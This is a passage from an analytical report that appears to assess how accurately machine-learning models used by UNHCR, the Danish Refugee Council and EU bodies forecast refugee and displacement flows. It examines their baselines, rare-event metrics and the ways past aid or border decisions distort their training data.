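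Henningsen tested the model on March to June 2024. The main score was log loss, which is zero for a perfect forecast and penalises confident mistakes heavily. At the 2,000 threshold, it was 0.26 one month ahead and 0.31 six months ahead. Giving every country the average probabilities (about 3% for a sudden increase, 33% for a continuing high outflow and 64% for neither) would score about 0.76. The model clearly distinguishes countries that produce refugees from those that don't. But it could do most of this using the countries' slow-changing features, and Henningsen does not compare it with a "no change" forecast.

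The scores improve at higher thresholds. For forecasts six months ahead, log loss falls to 0.17 at the 25,000 threshold. Henningsen takes this as a sign that larger crises give clearer warnings. That may be true, but a higher threshold also moves more countries into the "no significant outflow" class, which is the easiest to predict, so the score would probably improve even without clearer warnings.

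Log loss combines all three classes, but the calibration results cover each one separately. One month ahead at the 2,000 threshold, the predicted probability of a sudden increase differed from the observed frequency by 10 percentage points on average, although only about 3% of cases were sudden increases. The gap was 13 points for continuing high outflows, which were about ten times as common. The model was overconfident when it gave a fairly high probability of a sudden increase. These results may be too favorable, because Henningsen used the test data to adjust the probabilities to the right class proportions, which a live forecaster would not know. Henningsen advises against using the model as an automatic trigger.

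*Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa*, a later UNHCR paper, says this model predicted sudden increases with over 80% accuracy. Henningsen does not report that figure. The closest figure Henningsen reports is a c-statistic above 0.79. The c-statistic is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of the event than to a randomly chosen case without it.

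An accuracy of 80% would mean little for events as rare as sudden increases in displacement. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 cases are sudden increases. A model that never predicted one would be 97% accurate. A model that correctly classified 80% of the increases and 80% of the other cases would identify 24 of the 30 increases but also raise 194 false alarms, so only 11% of its warnings would be right.

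An earlier version of the model had this problem. Henningsen and Del Panta (2023) tested yearly forecasts for 2021 in *Early Warning for Forced Displacement*, a draft that UNHCR put online as work in progress. The refugee model was 88% accurate, but it caught none of the seven sudden increases, and the two it predicted didn't happen. A similar model for IDPs was 82% accurate and caught none of five. At predicting whether a sudden increase would happen, both models were less accurate than always answering "no". The 2025 version uses monthly data and a different method to handle rare events, so it may do better, but Henningsen doesn't report how many sudden increases it caught.

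A similar model from another team gives a better idea of what an aid agency could expect. UNHCR (2025) published slides from a workshop at which the EconAI research group presented yearly warnings of new refugee crises. The group defined a crisis as a year in which more than 500 people per million inhabitants fled, and a new crisis as one that followed at least one year below that level. Of the 52 new crises between 2019 and 2023, the model predicted 7 when the alarm threshold was high, with one false alarm. When the threshold was very low, it predicted 39 but raised 167 false alarms. An agency that can prepare cheaply might accept about four false alarms for every correct one, but one that must move staff and supplies each time probably couldn't.

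### CLIFDEW-GRID: small areas and rare surges

CLIFDEW-GRID, which UNHCR described in two reports in early 2026, forecasts departures from much smaller areas. It divides 25 countries in East, Central and West Africa into 6,221 squares, or cells, each about 55 kilometres across. For each cell, it predicts one, three and six months ahead whether the number of people fleeing abroad in a month will be:

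- small, from 0 to 10 people;
- medium, from 11 to 500 people;
- large, more than 500 people.

The target covers only people whom UNHCR later registered as refugees or asylum-seekers in another country. UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change* gives 10.4 million such registrations for the 25 countries between 2009 and 2024, compared with 89.1 million internal displacements caused by conflict. The target therefore excludes most of the region's displacement.

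The record of where people came from is partly an estimate. Only a third of the registrations give a precise place of origin, so UNHCR used another model to assign many of the rest to cells, based partly on the distribution of buildings. That model chose the right cell about 85% of the time. The figure was 93% when the records that UNHCR could place with certainty were included.

From January 2010 to September 2025, 90.5% of the monthly counts were zero, and fewer than 0.3% were large. A model that always predicted a small outflow would therefore be right more than nine times out of ten but miss every crisis. About four-fifths of the zeros are easy to predict because they come from cells that never produced a refugee in this period, many of them in the Sahara or the Congo rainforest. It is harder to predict the zeros from places that are calm now but from which thousands may flee next month.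 Most surges also last only one to three months, so forecasting one six months ahead usually means predicting it before it has begun.

UNHCR compared five models with a "no change" baseline:

- LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, uses up to a year of past counts alongside data on climate, conflict and living conditions.
- A convolutional neural network treats the monthly maps like frames of a video and looks for patterns across space and time.
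- A ConvLSTM reads the maps in order and keeps a memory of earlier months.
- A hierarchical ConvLSTM does the same but combines local patterns with wider regional ones.
- An ensemble takes a weighted average of the other models' predictions.

The tests covered 2024 and 2025. For rare events, the most important measures are precision, the share of warnings that are right, and recall, the share of events that the model predicts. Both depend on the alarm level. For large outflows, UNHCR's results tables give the area under the precision-recall curve instead of precision or recall. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score less than 0.003 here.

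| Months ahead | No change | LightGBM | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The ensemble did best at every horizon, and each neural network alone did worse than LightGBM. For medium outflows, LightGBM was best and still scored 0.77 six months ahead. For small outflows, every model scored above 0.99, as did a forecast of "no change".

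According to UNHCR's main report, the system also correctly predicted just over 53% of large outflows up to six months ahead, and it tended to miss outflows more often than it raised false alarms. For every 100 large outflows, it would therefore predict about 53, miss about 47 and raise fewer than 47 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings should be right. This is a good result for such rare events, and much better than the 2021 test of the country model, although nearly half of large outflows would still come without a warning.

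The table probably exaggerates the advantage over "no change". The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks cells by risk, but "no change" only assigns each cell to a class and can't rank cells within a class. UNHCR also reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single alarm level, for all three classes together. On that measure, the ensemble and "no change" were almost equal three months ahead (0.757 and 0.756) and six months ahead (0.667 and 0.653), and "no change" was slightly better one month ahead. UNHCR doesn't give this comparison for large outflows alone, where the ensemble might have a clearer lead.

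The two reports also differ on how UNHCR chose the ensemble's weights. According to the technical paper, UNHCR used separate validation data, but the main report says it used the test data. If the main report is right, the ensemble's scores are somewhat too high, because UNHCR tuned the ensemble on the same months it used to evaluate it.

The system did well in Burundi, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people tend to leave neighbouring cells at the same time and there are many past cases to learn from. It did worse around Lake Chad and in parts of West Africa, where large outflows were more isolated. This is a serious weakness for an early-warning system, because a new crisis is likely to start somewhere with few past cases.

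UNHCR has built an internal dashboard for the forecasts and demonstrated it to officials from Kenya, Ethiopia, Somalia and Chad at the November 2025 workshop.

### Past aid and border decisions in the training data

All three systems depend heavily on displacement continuing where it already exists. In the 2023 draft, the number of refugees a country had already produced was by far the most useful input for predicting further refugees. In Somalia, the average of past arrivals predicted new arrivals about as well as machine learning. CLIFDEW-GRID shows the most progress on sudden surges, although its advantage over a forecast of "no change" is uncertain.

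None of the tests accounts for past aid or border decisions. The inputs UNHCR lists for the three systems include neither aid deliveries nor border closures. The closest inputs are general measures of a country's capacity to cope, in Henningsen's model, and the distance from each cell to a border, in CLIFDEW-GRID. That distance is the same whether the border is open or closed.

But those decisions did affect the data the models learned from. If food aid arrived in most past droughts, a model learns how many people flee a drought when there is food aid. Its hindcasts may look accurate because the test years had similar aid, but its forecasts would be too low after donors cut their budgets. A border closure could also affect the systems in opposite ways. People who can't leave Somalia may move to another region of the country, which adds to the arrivals that Jetson predicts. CLIFDEW-GRID's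 data miss people stopped at a border because they never register abroad, so the place they fled looks calmer than it was.

Adding aid as an input would not by itself solve this. Agencies send the most aid where they expect the most displacement, so a model could learn to predict more displacement wherever aid arrives.

The problem could grow if agencies use CLIFDEW-GRID as UNHCR intends. UNHCR suggests using the six-month forecasts to choose where to try to prevent displacement, for example by repairing wells or mediating in local conflicts, and it retrains the models every three months. As in the Akobo example, successful prevention would then look like a forecasting error. UNHCR also suggests that organisations adjust their confidence in the model for each region according to how accurate its forecasts prove there. They would then lose confidence in it in regions where acting on its warnings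 had kept people at home. UNHCR recommends counting prevented displacement as a success, but it does not adjust its accuracy scores to do so.

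## Tests on past data: the Danish Refugee Council's models

The Council has tested both its models on past data and published the results. Foresight forecasts how many people from a country will be displaced at the end of each of the next three years. AHEAD forecasts how many internally displaced people a province or district will have in three to four months. On average, Foresight's forecasts were closer to the actual numbers than aid agencies' planning figures were, and AHEAD's were closer than two simple baselines. Both models were much less accurate when displacement rose suddenly.

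### How Foresight works

The Council and IBM began building Foresight in early 2018 with support from the Danish foreign ministry and IBM's corporate citizenship programme, according to *Machine learning in action for the humanitarian sector* (2019). *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) reports that the team started from interviews with thousands of people on the move. The team grouped the interviewees' reasons for leaving, such as conflict, poverty and a lack of rights, and looked for national statistics to represent each group. The 2026 version uses 148 indicators from 18 open sources.

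Some reasons for leaving had no matching statistic. Interviewees often said they left because others were leaving, but the team could not turn this into a model input. These people resemble the "trackers" in Palacio-Vera's theory, whose behaviour can make a forecast self-fulfilling.

Foresight uses gradient boosting, like UNHCR's country model, and has a separate model for each horizon:

forecast for h years ahead = f_h(x), with h = 0, 1, 2 or 3.

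Here x is the country's latest set of indicators, and h = 0 is the current year, for which official figures aren't yet available. Because each horizon is forecast separately, an error in the one-year forecast doesn't carry over into the two-year forecast. Many indicators are published late, sometimes by several years. Foresight estimates the missing values from each indicator's own past values, so the estimates may miss the effects of a recent war.

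Foresight forecasts one total per country, which combines IDPs with refugees and asylum-seekers abroad. It doesn't predict where people will go, and it leaves out displacement caused mainly by disasters. It uses only the country's own data, so a war in a neighbouring country has no direct effect on the forecast.

Nair and colleagues give each forecast a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so about half of all outcomes should fall inside it. They had too little data to test whether this is true, and nobody else has been able to check it.

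### What Foresight can't show about a policy

Staff can also ask Foresight "what if" questions, such as what would happen if conflict rose by 5%. Nair and colleagues decided against answering these by changing the main model's inputs and running it again, because the training data were sparse and the model was unstable when they altered its inputs. Decision trees are prone to this problem because they divide each input at cut-off points. A forecast may stay the same as conflict rises, then jump when conflict passes a cut-off. With few years of data, the position of the cut-offs depends partly on chance.

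Foresight therefore uses elasticities for its scenarios. An elasticity is the percentage change in displacement that goes with a 1% change in something else. The team estimated these with simple linear regressions and applied them to the main model's forecast:

scenario forecast = original forecast × (1 + elasticity × change in conflict).

In a hypothetical case where the original forecast is 2 million people and the elasticity is 0.4, a 10% rise in conflict increases the forecast by 4%, to 2.08 million. For Myanmar, the estimates were not statistically significant, so the team used figures from a group of 25 countries. A scenario for Myanmar may therefore reflect conditions in the other countries more than those in Myanmar.

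An elasticity measures a correlation, so it may not show what a policy would do. If harvests also failed in the years with the most fighting, the elasticity for conflict will include some of the effect of hunger, and a ceasefire would reduce displacement by less than the scenario suggests. The user must also supply the policy's effect on conflict. To estimate how mediation would change displacement, for example, they would first need to know how much fighting it would prevent.

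Foresight can't help with some policies. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020), a description of the model that the Council and IBM completed for a UN review, states that Foresight doesn't directly account for changes in border policy or the cost of moving. It also lists advocacy that explains "consequences of donor policy shifts" among the model's uses, but the elasticities are too weak a basis for that. They are more useful for turning experts' guesses into numbers consistently, as when the Council estimated displacement from Syria if American forces left and Islamic State returned.

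Nair and colleagues built a second tool, a network of probable causes in which experts decided which links were plausible. The method doesn't allow loops, so the team removed the weakest links from any loops the experts had drawn. The network therefore can't show displacement leading to aid that then reduces displacement.

### "No change" is a strong rival

The first hindcasts covered Afghanistan and Myanmar from 2010 to 2015. The model card gives these mean absolute percentage errors:

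| Country and method | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, Foresight | 6.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Afghanistan, no change | 7.0% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Myanmar, Foresight | 8.1% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Myanmar, no change | 15.1% | 19.0% | 22.2% |

In Afghanistan, Foresight did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. In Myanmar, it had a clear advantage one year ahead, but most of that advantage was gone by the third year. Each figure is an average of only about six forecasts, so small differences mean little. For instance, Afghanistan is probably not really easier to forecast two years ahead than one.

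A longer test, covering 2010 to 2019, was more favourable to Foresight. One year ahead, its error was 8% in Afghanistan and 10% in Myanmar, compared with 11.2% and 15.4% for a forecast of no change. But Nair and colleagues found that Foresight would have missed Myanmar's largest crisis of the period, in 2017, when close to a million Rohingya fled.

The Council later extended Foresight to 26 countries. *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning* (Kjærum and Madsen, 2025) reports a mean error of 19% and a median of 11% across 214 historical forecasts. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of the forecasts were very wrong. Most of the forecasts must be hindcasts, because most are for 2015 to 2022 and Foresight came into use only in 2020, at first for two countries.

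Kjærum and Madsen don't report how accurate "no change" forecasts would have been in the same 214 cases. If their mean error were 25%, Foresight would be a clear improvement, but if it were 19%, the 148 indicators would have added nothing to average accuracy. Nair and colleagues chose gradient boosting because it performed best overall in their tests, but they acknowledge that "no change" is very competitive in several long crises.

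The worst forecast listed in the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast Report 2023* (2023) was for Ukraine in 2022. Foresight forecast 0.94 million displaced people, and the Council estimated the true number at 13.8 million. The forecast was almost 13 million people too low, but a 93% error in one of 214 forecasts raises the mean error by only about 0.4 percentage points. The Yemen forecast for the same year was almost exactly right, at 4.63 million against 4.60 million.

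Another large miss may be partly due to a difference in definitions. Foresight forecast 3.9 million displaced Somalis in 2022, and the Council's estimate of the actual number was 4.7 million. But the Council notes that the model leaves out more than a million people displaced by drought in Somalia that year. If the estimate includes them, Foresight may have predicted conflict displacement better than the comparison suggests.

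Across all countries, about 60% of the forecasts for the coming year were too low. This bias is mild, but underestimates are worse for an aid agency than overestimates.

### Foresight and aid planners

Humanitarian response plans are one of the few places where aid agencies record estimates made without a model. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz wanted this kind of estimate as a baseline for Jetson. Kjærum and Madsen examined 140 plans and found that the planning figures for displaced people were off by 22% on average, and that about 70% of the figures were too low.

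Foresight forecasts were available for 123 of these plans. The planning figures were off by 23% on average and Foresight's forecasts by 19%, with median errors of 17% and 12%. In an earlier comparison, Nair and colleagues found that Foresight was more accurate than the plans in 9 of 13 countries. This is weak evidence by itself, because a method only as accurate as the plans would do at least that well about 13% of the time. The larger comparison is more convincing, but it may be biased towards Foresight.

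One reason is that the two methods may have predicted different things. Planning figures usually cover displaced people in a country, while Foresight covers everyone displaced from it, including refugees abroad. About half of all displaced Syrians were outside Syria in 2022. Kjærum and Madsen don't explain whether they adjusted for this. If they didn't, Foresight's totals may have been easier to predict, because the number of refugees abroad could change more slowly than the number of people displaced at home.

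Foresight also had an advantage over the planners because its developers already knew the outcomes of the test years. They tried several models on those years and kept the best one, which tends to make the chosen model look better than it will be on new data. Some of the tests may also have used statistics that came out only after the planners had finished. The planners had to set their figures in advance, and agencies then acted on them.

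Kjærum and Madsen found no consistent method behind the planning figures, some of which come from scenarios. If a plan repeats the latest count, beating it is the same as beating a forecast of no change. Foresight is probably a modest improvement on current planning, but the 23% error it had to beat is a low standard.

Neither approach would have given adequate warning of the Rohingya crisis. UNHCR rated Bangladesh at medium risk of an emergency three weeks before the mass arrivals began. It had little emergency stock there and a small team looking after 34,000 registered refugees.

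### How AHEAD works

AHEAD, which the Council began developing in 2020, uses data on conflict, food insecurity, vegetation and underweight to predict the number of IDPs in each area. The main difficulty is that surveyors count displaced people at irregular intervals, and rarely in some areas.

AHEAD handles this with a Bayesian state-space model. The "state" is the number of displaced people in an area, which the model updates each month according to conditions there and in neighbouring areas. "Bayesian" means the model gives every unknown quantity a range of plausible values and narrows the range as data arrive. If a month has no count, the model estimates that month's number like any other unknown.

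Suppose surveyors count 10,000 IDPs in a province in January and 16,000 in April, and heavy fighting breaks out in March. A straight line between the two counts would add 2,000 people each month. A state-space model can instead place most of the increase after the fighting began, and so better estimate how violence affects displacement.

Kjærum and Madsen found that many areas reported exactly the same displacement figure month after month, and suspected that officials had copied old figures without counting again. They therefore built AHEAD as a hurdle model, which treats the chance that a figure stays the same separately from the size of any change.

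Copied figures also affect the scores. If an official copies last month's number, a forecast of "no change" is scored as exactly right, even if thousands of people have fled. A model that learns which figures are likely to stay the same can improve its score without getting better at predicting displacement.

AHEAD also assumes that the relationship between local conditions and displacement is the same everywhere and at all times. This allows patterns found in one province to be used for forecasts in another that has little data. But the assumption fails if mediation or early aid leads fewer people to flee at a given level of violence, which is a change the Council wants to use AHEAD to bring about.

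### AHEAD in Burkina Faso

Kjærum and Madsen tested AHEAD on seven past dates. For each date, they trained it on the data up to then and forecast displacement in 45 provinces four months later, which gave 315 forecasts in total. AHEAD's mean absolute percentage error was 15%. A baseline that assumed no change and one that continued each province's trend from the previous 24 months both had errors of 21%.

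This is better evidence than there is for Foresight, because it compares the model with two simple rules on the same cases. AHEAD reduced the error by more than a quarter, and its forecasts were too low about as often as too high (52% were too low). But the 315 hindcasts come from only seven dates and are not independent, since one offensive or one round of surveys can affect many provinces at once. They also all come from one country, while the Council is setting up AHEAD in six others and the World Food Programme is testing it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan.

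The errors were larger when displacement surged. The average error was 21% in the quarter of cases with the largest increases in numbers (more than 4,759 people over three months) and 34% in the quarter with the largest percentage increases (above 35.4%).

Kjærum and Madsen don't say how the baselines did in these cases. If displacement rises by exactly 35.4%, a forecast of "no change" is 26% too low, and the error grows with larger increases. AHEAD may therefore still have beaten "no change" in surges, or it may have lost its advantage when an accurate forecast would have been most useful.

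The long horizon probably explains some of the difficulty. *The short-term dynamics of conflict-driven displacement* (Zens and Thalheimer, 2025) used weekly data from Somalia and found that people fled soon after conflict events. If that is also true in Burkina Faso, a model forecasting four months ahead often has to predict the fighting as well as the displacement it causes.

### AHEAD as an alarm

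For anticipatory action, the exact number forecast matters less than whether it passes the trigger. Kjærum and Madsen tested a trigger of 1,200 additional displaced people, close to the 1,000 that the Council chose for Akobo in South Sudan. AHEAD led to the right decision in 69% of cases. Another 17% were misses, in which more than 1,200 people became displaced without an alarm, and 14% were false alarms.

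These are percentages of all cases, so they don't show what share of alarms were right. That depends on how often displacement rose by more than 1,200, which Kjærum and Madsen don't report. If it did so in 40 cases out of 100, AHEAD would have caught 23 of the 40 increases and raised 37 alarms, 14 of them false. An agency that never acted would have been right 60% of the time, so AHEAD's 69% would be a modest improvement.

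With a trigger of 10,000 people, AHEAD would have raised an alarm in 12% of cases, and 90% of its decisions would have been right. This sounds much better, but increases of that size are rarer, and never raising an alarm might also be right about 90% of the time. The two published figures leave a wide range of possibilities:

| If false alarms made up | Alarms that were right | Large increases that AHEAD caught | Accuracy of never acting |
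|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of all cases | 100% | 55% | 78% |
| 6% of all cases | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% of all cases | 17% | 100% | 98% |

Acting on AHEAD's alarms is better than never acting only if more than half of them are right, although an agency that can respond cheaply might accept a lower share. Kjærum and Madsen suggest acting on the forecast alone only when the response is cheap, carries little risk or would be useful anyway. For expensive or risky steps, they would also wait for warning signs from the community.

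They tested one such sign in the Sahel, using interviews about whether people could move around freely. The alarm went off when 40% or fewer felt they could, and it correctly predicted whether the area would have a very violent month 81% of the time. But they defined "very violent" as the top quarter of cases, so always predicting "no" would be right about 75% of the time. The interviews also overlapped too little with the displacement data to show whether adding the sign would improve AHEAD's alarms.

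### Who checked the models

Most of the accuracy figures come from people who built the models. Nair worked at IBM, and Madsen and Kjærum at the Council. They have published code for both models and replication data for AHEAD, so outsiders could rerun the tests. Petrova compared forecasting tools using the developers' own results, and noted that beating a single simple baseline may not reveal much.

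In 2020, the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian coordination office, arranged a peer review of Foresight, the main outside check on the model. UNHCR's innovation team reviewed it, drawing on the agency's experience with Jetson. The Centre's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020) summarises the findings. The reviewers judged Foresight suitable for national planning, but not for targeting aid or making decisions in real time. They found that it worked mainly for long-running crises and didn't capture sudden ones.

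They also praised its strong results in long-running crises such as Afghanistan's. That praise was too generous, because the model card showed that a forecast of "no change" did about as well there.

The reviewers asked the developers to compare Foresight with a simple linear model, measure how much each input mattered and test it on more sudden crises. They also wanted evidence of what the model added for a specific use, and guidance on what to do when a forecast was wrong. The Council has since tested Foresight on many more countries and compared it with response plans. Kjærum and Madsen describe a version that includes linear models alongside the boosted trees, but don't report how accurate a linear model is by itself.

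The Centre for Humanitarian Data's review of the model covered only two of five planned steps, according to *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model*. The Centre postponed the ethical review because the Council had not yet decided what actions would follow from the forecasts. The model card includes a question about what happens if a forecast is wrong, but not about what happens if people act on a forecast and change the outcome.

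### What a low error on a stock conceals

Foresight's typical error can be larger than the change it predicts. In early 2023 it forecast that the number of people displaced from the Democratic Republic of the Congo would rise that year by just over 250,000, or about 4%, from about 6.6 million. The median error in the Council's tests was 11%, which here would be about 730,000 people. A forecast can therefore have an error below the median and still be wrong about whether displacement will rise or fall. The same is true of the Council's global forecasts, including the one for 2026, which add up these national changes.

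Even a perfect forecast of the stock can be misleading. In 2025 the number of people internally displaced by conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo fell from 6.2 million to 4.3 million. Yet IDMC recorded 9.7 million new movements there during the year, more than ever before, according to Down To Earth's *Over 82 million people displaced within their own countries in 2025*. In Goma, a city which had sheltered 714,000 displaced people, the number fell by 97% after the rebel group M23 took control and people were forced to return. Thousands found their homes destroyed or occupied. An agency that cut its aid budget because a model had correctly predicted the fall to 4.3 million would have made a serious mistake.

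Forecasting flows would avoid some of these problems. Zens and Thalheimer's model predicts new displacement each week, using records of eight million movements in Somalia between 2017 and 2023, and it outperformed standard baselines. But few places have such frequent data. Where surveys are a few months apart, people can flee and return between two counts without appearing in the stock that AHEAD predicts.

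## Tests on past data: models built for or funded by the European Union

European models mostly forecast flows, such as how many people will apply for asylum or how many illegal crossings border guards will detect in a given period. Unlike in the Council's forecasts of stocks, returns can't cancel out new arrivals in these counts. But both counts depend on whether people can reach Europe and whether officials record them.

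The EU's asylum agency helped develop DynENet, which forecasts asylum applications. EU research money paid for EUMigraTool, a forecasting website for aid groups. Researchers at the European Commission have built two models of irregular border crossings, the more recent one for the Pact on Migration and Asylum.

### How DynENet works

The main technical account of DynENet is by Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin (2022), in *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale*. The team included staff of the asylum agency and of the Commission's Joint Research Centre. DynENet forecasts weekly applications by each nationality in each destination country, and it fits a separate model to every pair, such as Syrians in Germany. Besides past applications, it uses four kinds of data:

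- **News events** in countries of origin and transit come from GDELT, a database of events reported in the world's media. The team selected 240 types of event and weighted each by how likely it seemed to make people leave or stay.
- **Google searches** cover 17 topics, including passports, refugees and the names of transit and destination countries.
- **Border detections** are Frontex's monthly counts of illegal crossings, by nationality and route.
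- **Recognition rates** are the share of asylum decisions in each destination that grant protection.

The system first looks for sudden changes in each input and estimates how far ahead of applications it tends to move. It then fits a regression to the past year of data, giving each input a weight β. With only about 52 weeks of data and hundreds of possible inputs, an ordinary regression would fit the past perfectly and predict badly. DynENet therefore uses an elastic net, which penalises large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

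average squared error + λ × (½ × sum of |β| + ¼ × sum of β²).

The first part of the penalty sets the weights of uninformative inputs to exactly zero, which removes them from the model. When several inputs rise and fall together, the first part alone would tend to keep only one, so the second part shares the weight among them. A higher λ strengthens both effects, and the system chooses λ by testing which values give the best predictions. It repeats the procedure every week, so an input can drop out and later return.

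If searches for "passport" change five weeks before applications do, the system can forecast applications four weeks ahead using searches that have already happened. If they change only one week before, it must first forecast the searches, which adds another source of error.

For Syrians in Germany, the best predictors changed markedly in the summer of 2018. Until then, they included the recognition rate in Greece and searches about Egypt. Afterwards, they included searches about Germany and Lebanon, and events in Turkey. Carammia and colleagues interpret such shifts as changes in the migration process itself, and suggest that the results help identify causes.

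The shifts may instead be partly due to chance. By default, DynENet looks for leading inputs with a test at the 5% significance level, so if 200 inputs had no connection with asylum applications, about ten would pass. The elastic net would remove some of these, but probably not all. Even an input that predicts applications well need not cause them. For example, searches for "Germany" may rise because people have already decided to go there.

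Researchers also disagree about how useful Google search data are for forecasting migration. At a workshop in November 2025, Haodong Qi of Malmö University said that migration intentions measured with Google Trends do not match actual flows and so do not allow accurate forecasts. Qi had better results for flows from Somalia to the EU with models that combined many inputs, including media events and detailed local climate data. *Forecasting and New Technologies in Migration and Asylum Governance* (EMN Luxembourg & EMN France, 2025) contains the organisers' summary of the talks.

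### DynENet against a standard baseline

Carammia and colleagues simulated weekly forecasts from April 2017 to September 2019, using only information available at the time. Their baseline was ARIMA, a standard time-series method that here used only past applications. It predicts from the latest figure and error, and its forecasts drift back towards the average.

| Test | DynENet | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
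| Syrians in Germany, mean error | 7% | 15.2% |
| Syrians in Germany, median error | 4% | 14.7% |
| Afghans in Europe, four weeks from 30 December 2018 | 0.6% too high | 17.5% too low |

The Syrian results are impressive because they cover more than two years of forecasts for one of Europe's largest flows. The near-perfect Afghan result proves little because it is a single forecast, chosen as an illustration. Carammia and colleagues also compared the methods on 70 flows, from seven countries of origin to nine destinations and Europe as a whole, and DynENet did better on nearly all of them.

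Asylum applications fall when offices close at Christmas and Easter, then recover when the offices reopen. The baseline, a form of ARIMA with no seasonal term, can't predict the fall. A rule that repeated the previous year's holiday pattern might have been harder to beat.

Carammia and colleagues also report that nearly all the forecasts for Syrians in Germany stayed within two standard errors of a moving average, and take this as a sign that the system performs well. But a forecast that repeated the moving average would always pass this test. The comparison with actual applications is much stronger evidence.

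The test years were also fairly favourable, because they came after the large arrivals of 2015–2016 and ended six months before the pandemic closed borders. DynENet's largest errors for Syrians in Germany were mostly at the start of the test, when its training data still included the sharp change that followed the EU's March 2016 agreement with Turkey. It anticipated a few changes but usually adapted after a short delay, which in a four-week forecast can mean missing the start of a surge.

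### Does the asylum agency use it?

By 2023 the agency had not adopted DynENet's forecasts for general use. *Predicting Irregular Migration* (Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden, 2023), a study for the German research institute SWP, found that staff regarded the model as "work in progress" and considered its forecasts too unreliable to share with the Commission or member states. The reports they shared covered only the relative importance of different causes of migration.

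This was an odd compromise, because the published tests had checked the forecasts but not the ranking of causes. The ranking may well be less reliable than the forecasts. When several inputs rise and fall together, a model can predict well but attribute most of the effect to the wrong one.

At the November 2025 workshop, the agency's senior analyst Constantinos Melachrinos said its forecasting now combines traditional time-series models, machine-learning models and analysis of events in countries of origin. Experts from member states then discuss the results and agree on scenarios with different probabilities. The workshop summary by EMN Luxembourg & EMN France does not name DynENet, so the agency may still use it as one of these models or may have replaced it. Either way, the published errors no longer describe what the agency produces, because they do not cover the experts' scenarios. Nobody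 has published a test of those scenarios.

### EUMigraTool and its "80% accuracy"

The ITFLOWS research project, which ran from September 2020 to 2023, designed EUMigraTool for aid groups and local authorities that receive asylum-seekers. The tool's large-scale model forecasts asylum applications one month ahead, using only public data.

The model starts with news headlines from GDELT. Software translates them into English, removes the names of countries and news outlets, and keeps only nouns, verbs and adjectives. A topic model then groups words that often appear together and calculates each topic's share of the news. A simple neural network combines these shares with past asylum applications and gives a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. It also breaks the forecast down by sex and age.

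Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos (2024), in *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support*, report that the tool "has reached up to 80% accuracy in all the predictions". The measure behind this is the median relative error:

median of |actual − forecast| / actual.

An accuracy of 80% apparently means a median error of 20%. If so, at least half of the forecasts for a given flow missed by 20% or less, but the median doesn't measure how badly the others missed. The first test covered 19 months, from March 2018 to September 2019. If ten of the monthly forecasts missed by 20% and the other nine by 90%, the median would still be 20%, although the mean would be 53%. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos chose the median to reduce the effect of outliers, but those may be the months that matter most to an aid group that has to find beds.

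The words "up to" also leave it unclear how many flows reached this level. The developers tested 56 flows, from seven countries of origin to eight destinations. They rated a median error of up to 20% as very good and one above 40% as extremely poor. The model did well for pairs of countries with very many applicants. For some of the smallest flows, the error was either very low or very high, because a difference of a few people can be a large percentage of a small flow.

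A second test ran until June 2022, and the developers concluded from the similar results that performance was consistent over time. The similar results are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the second period contains the whole of the first, and a median over 52 months could stay the same even if the model failed completely during the first months of the pandemic. Petrova also found no baseline for the tool, so it isn't clear whether using news headlines made its forecasts more accurate than repeating last month's applications.

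### Flee: where people go after they flee

EUMigraTool's small-scale model covers movement from conflict areas to camps and neighbouring countries. It uses Flee, a program from Brunel University in London that simulates individual travellers, or agents, who follow simple rules. The user enters a map of conflict zones, towns, camps and the roads between them, and sets the agents' speed and their chance of leaving each place. The agents move along the roads until they reach a camp.

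*VECMAtk*, an account of software for testing simulations, describes Flee as a model of how incoming refugees spread across camps. According to Petrova, Flee takes the total number of refugees from registration records. Flee is therefore useful for deciding which camps to supply, but its tests don't show that it can predict how many people will flee.

Petrova gives Flee's average relative difference as 0.377 to 0.446, depending on the country. Flee's developers usually calculate this by adding up how far off the prediction is at each camp and dividing by the total number of refugees. If two camps receive 5,000 people each, but Flee predicts 7,000 and 3,000, the predictions are off by 4,000 in total and the error is 0.4. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 people are in the wrong camp, so an error of 0.4 means that Flee puts about a fifth of people in the wrong place.

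For EUMigraTool's version, Petrova reports errors from 0.19 to 0.84, with the highest when numbers changed suddenly and sharply. If the project calculated these errors the same way, the model placed between about 10% and 42% of people in the wrong camp. These errors don't affect the 80% figure, which is for the large-scale model alone.

Flee was tested against more demanding baselines than EUMigraTool's large-scale model. One baseline keeps each camp's share of refugees fixed at its level after the first week or month. Flee's developers report that it outperformed this baseline, which suggests that roads and distances add some information beyond the early pattern of arrivals.

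### The trial with 17 aid groups

Over three years of EUMigraTool's development, seventeen aid groups working with migrants in Spain, Italy and Greece tested examples in workshops and answered surveys about the tool's design and possible uses. Most found it easy to use and expected it to help them.

The groups disagreed about whether a month's warning was enough. Some could arrange interpreters and legal advice in that time, or ask a funder to change a budget. Others could not find staff or supplies so quickly and wanted forecasts three months ahead. One centre that housed people after their first reception thought short-term forecasts would mainly help it match residents by nationality, food and religion. Several groups wanted numbers that the tool didn't provide, such as how many children would arrive without their parents.

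These answers are useful for designing a tool, but they describe what the groups expected to do. The surveys did not compare groups with and without the forecasts, or check whether anyone who acted on a forecast was better prepared.

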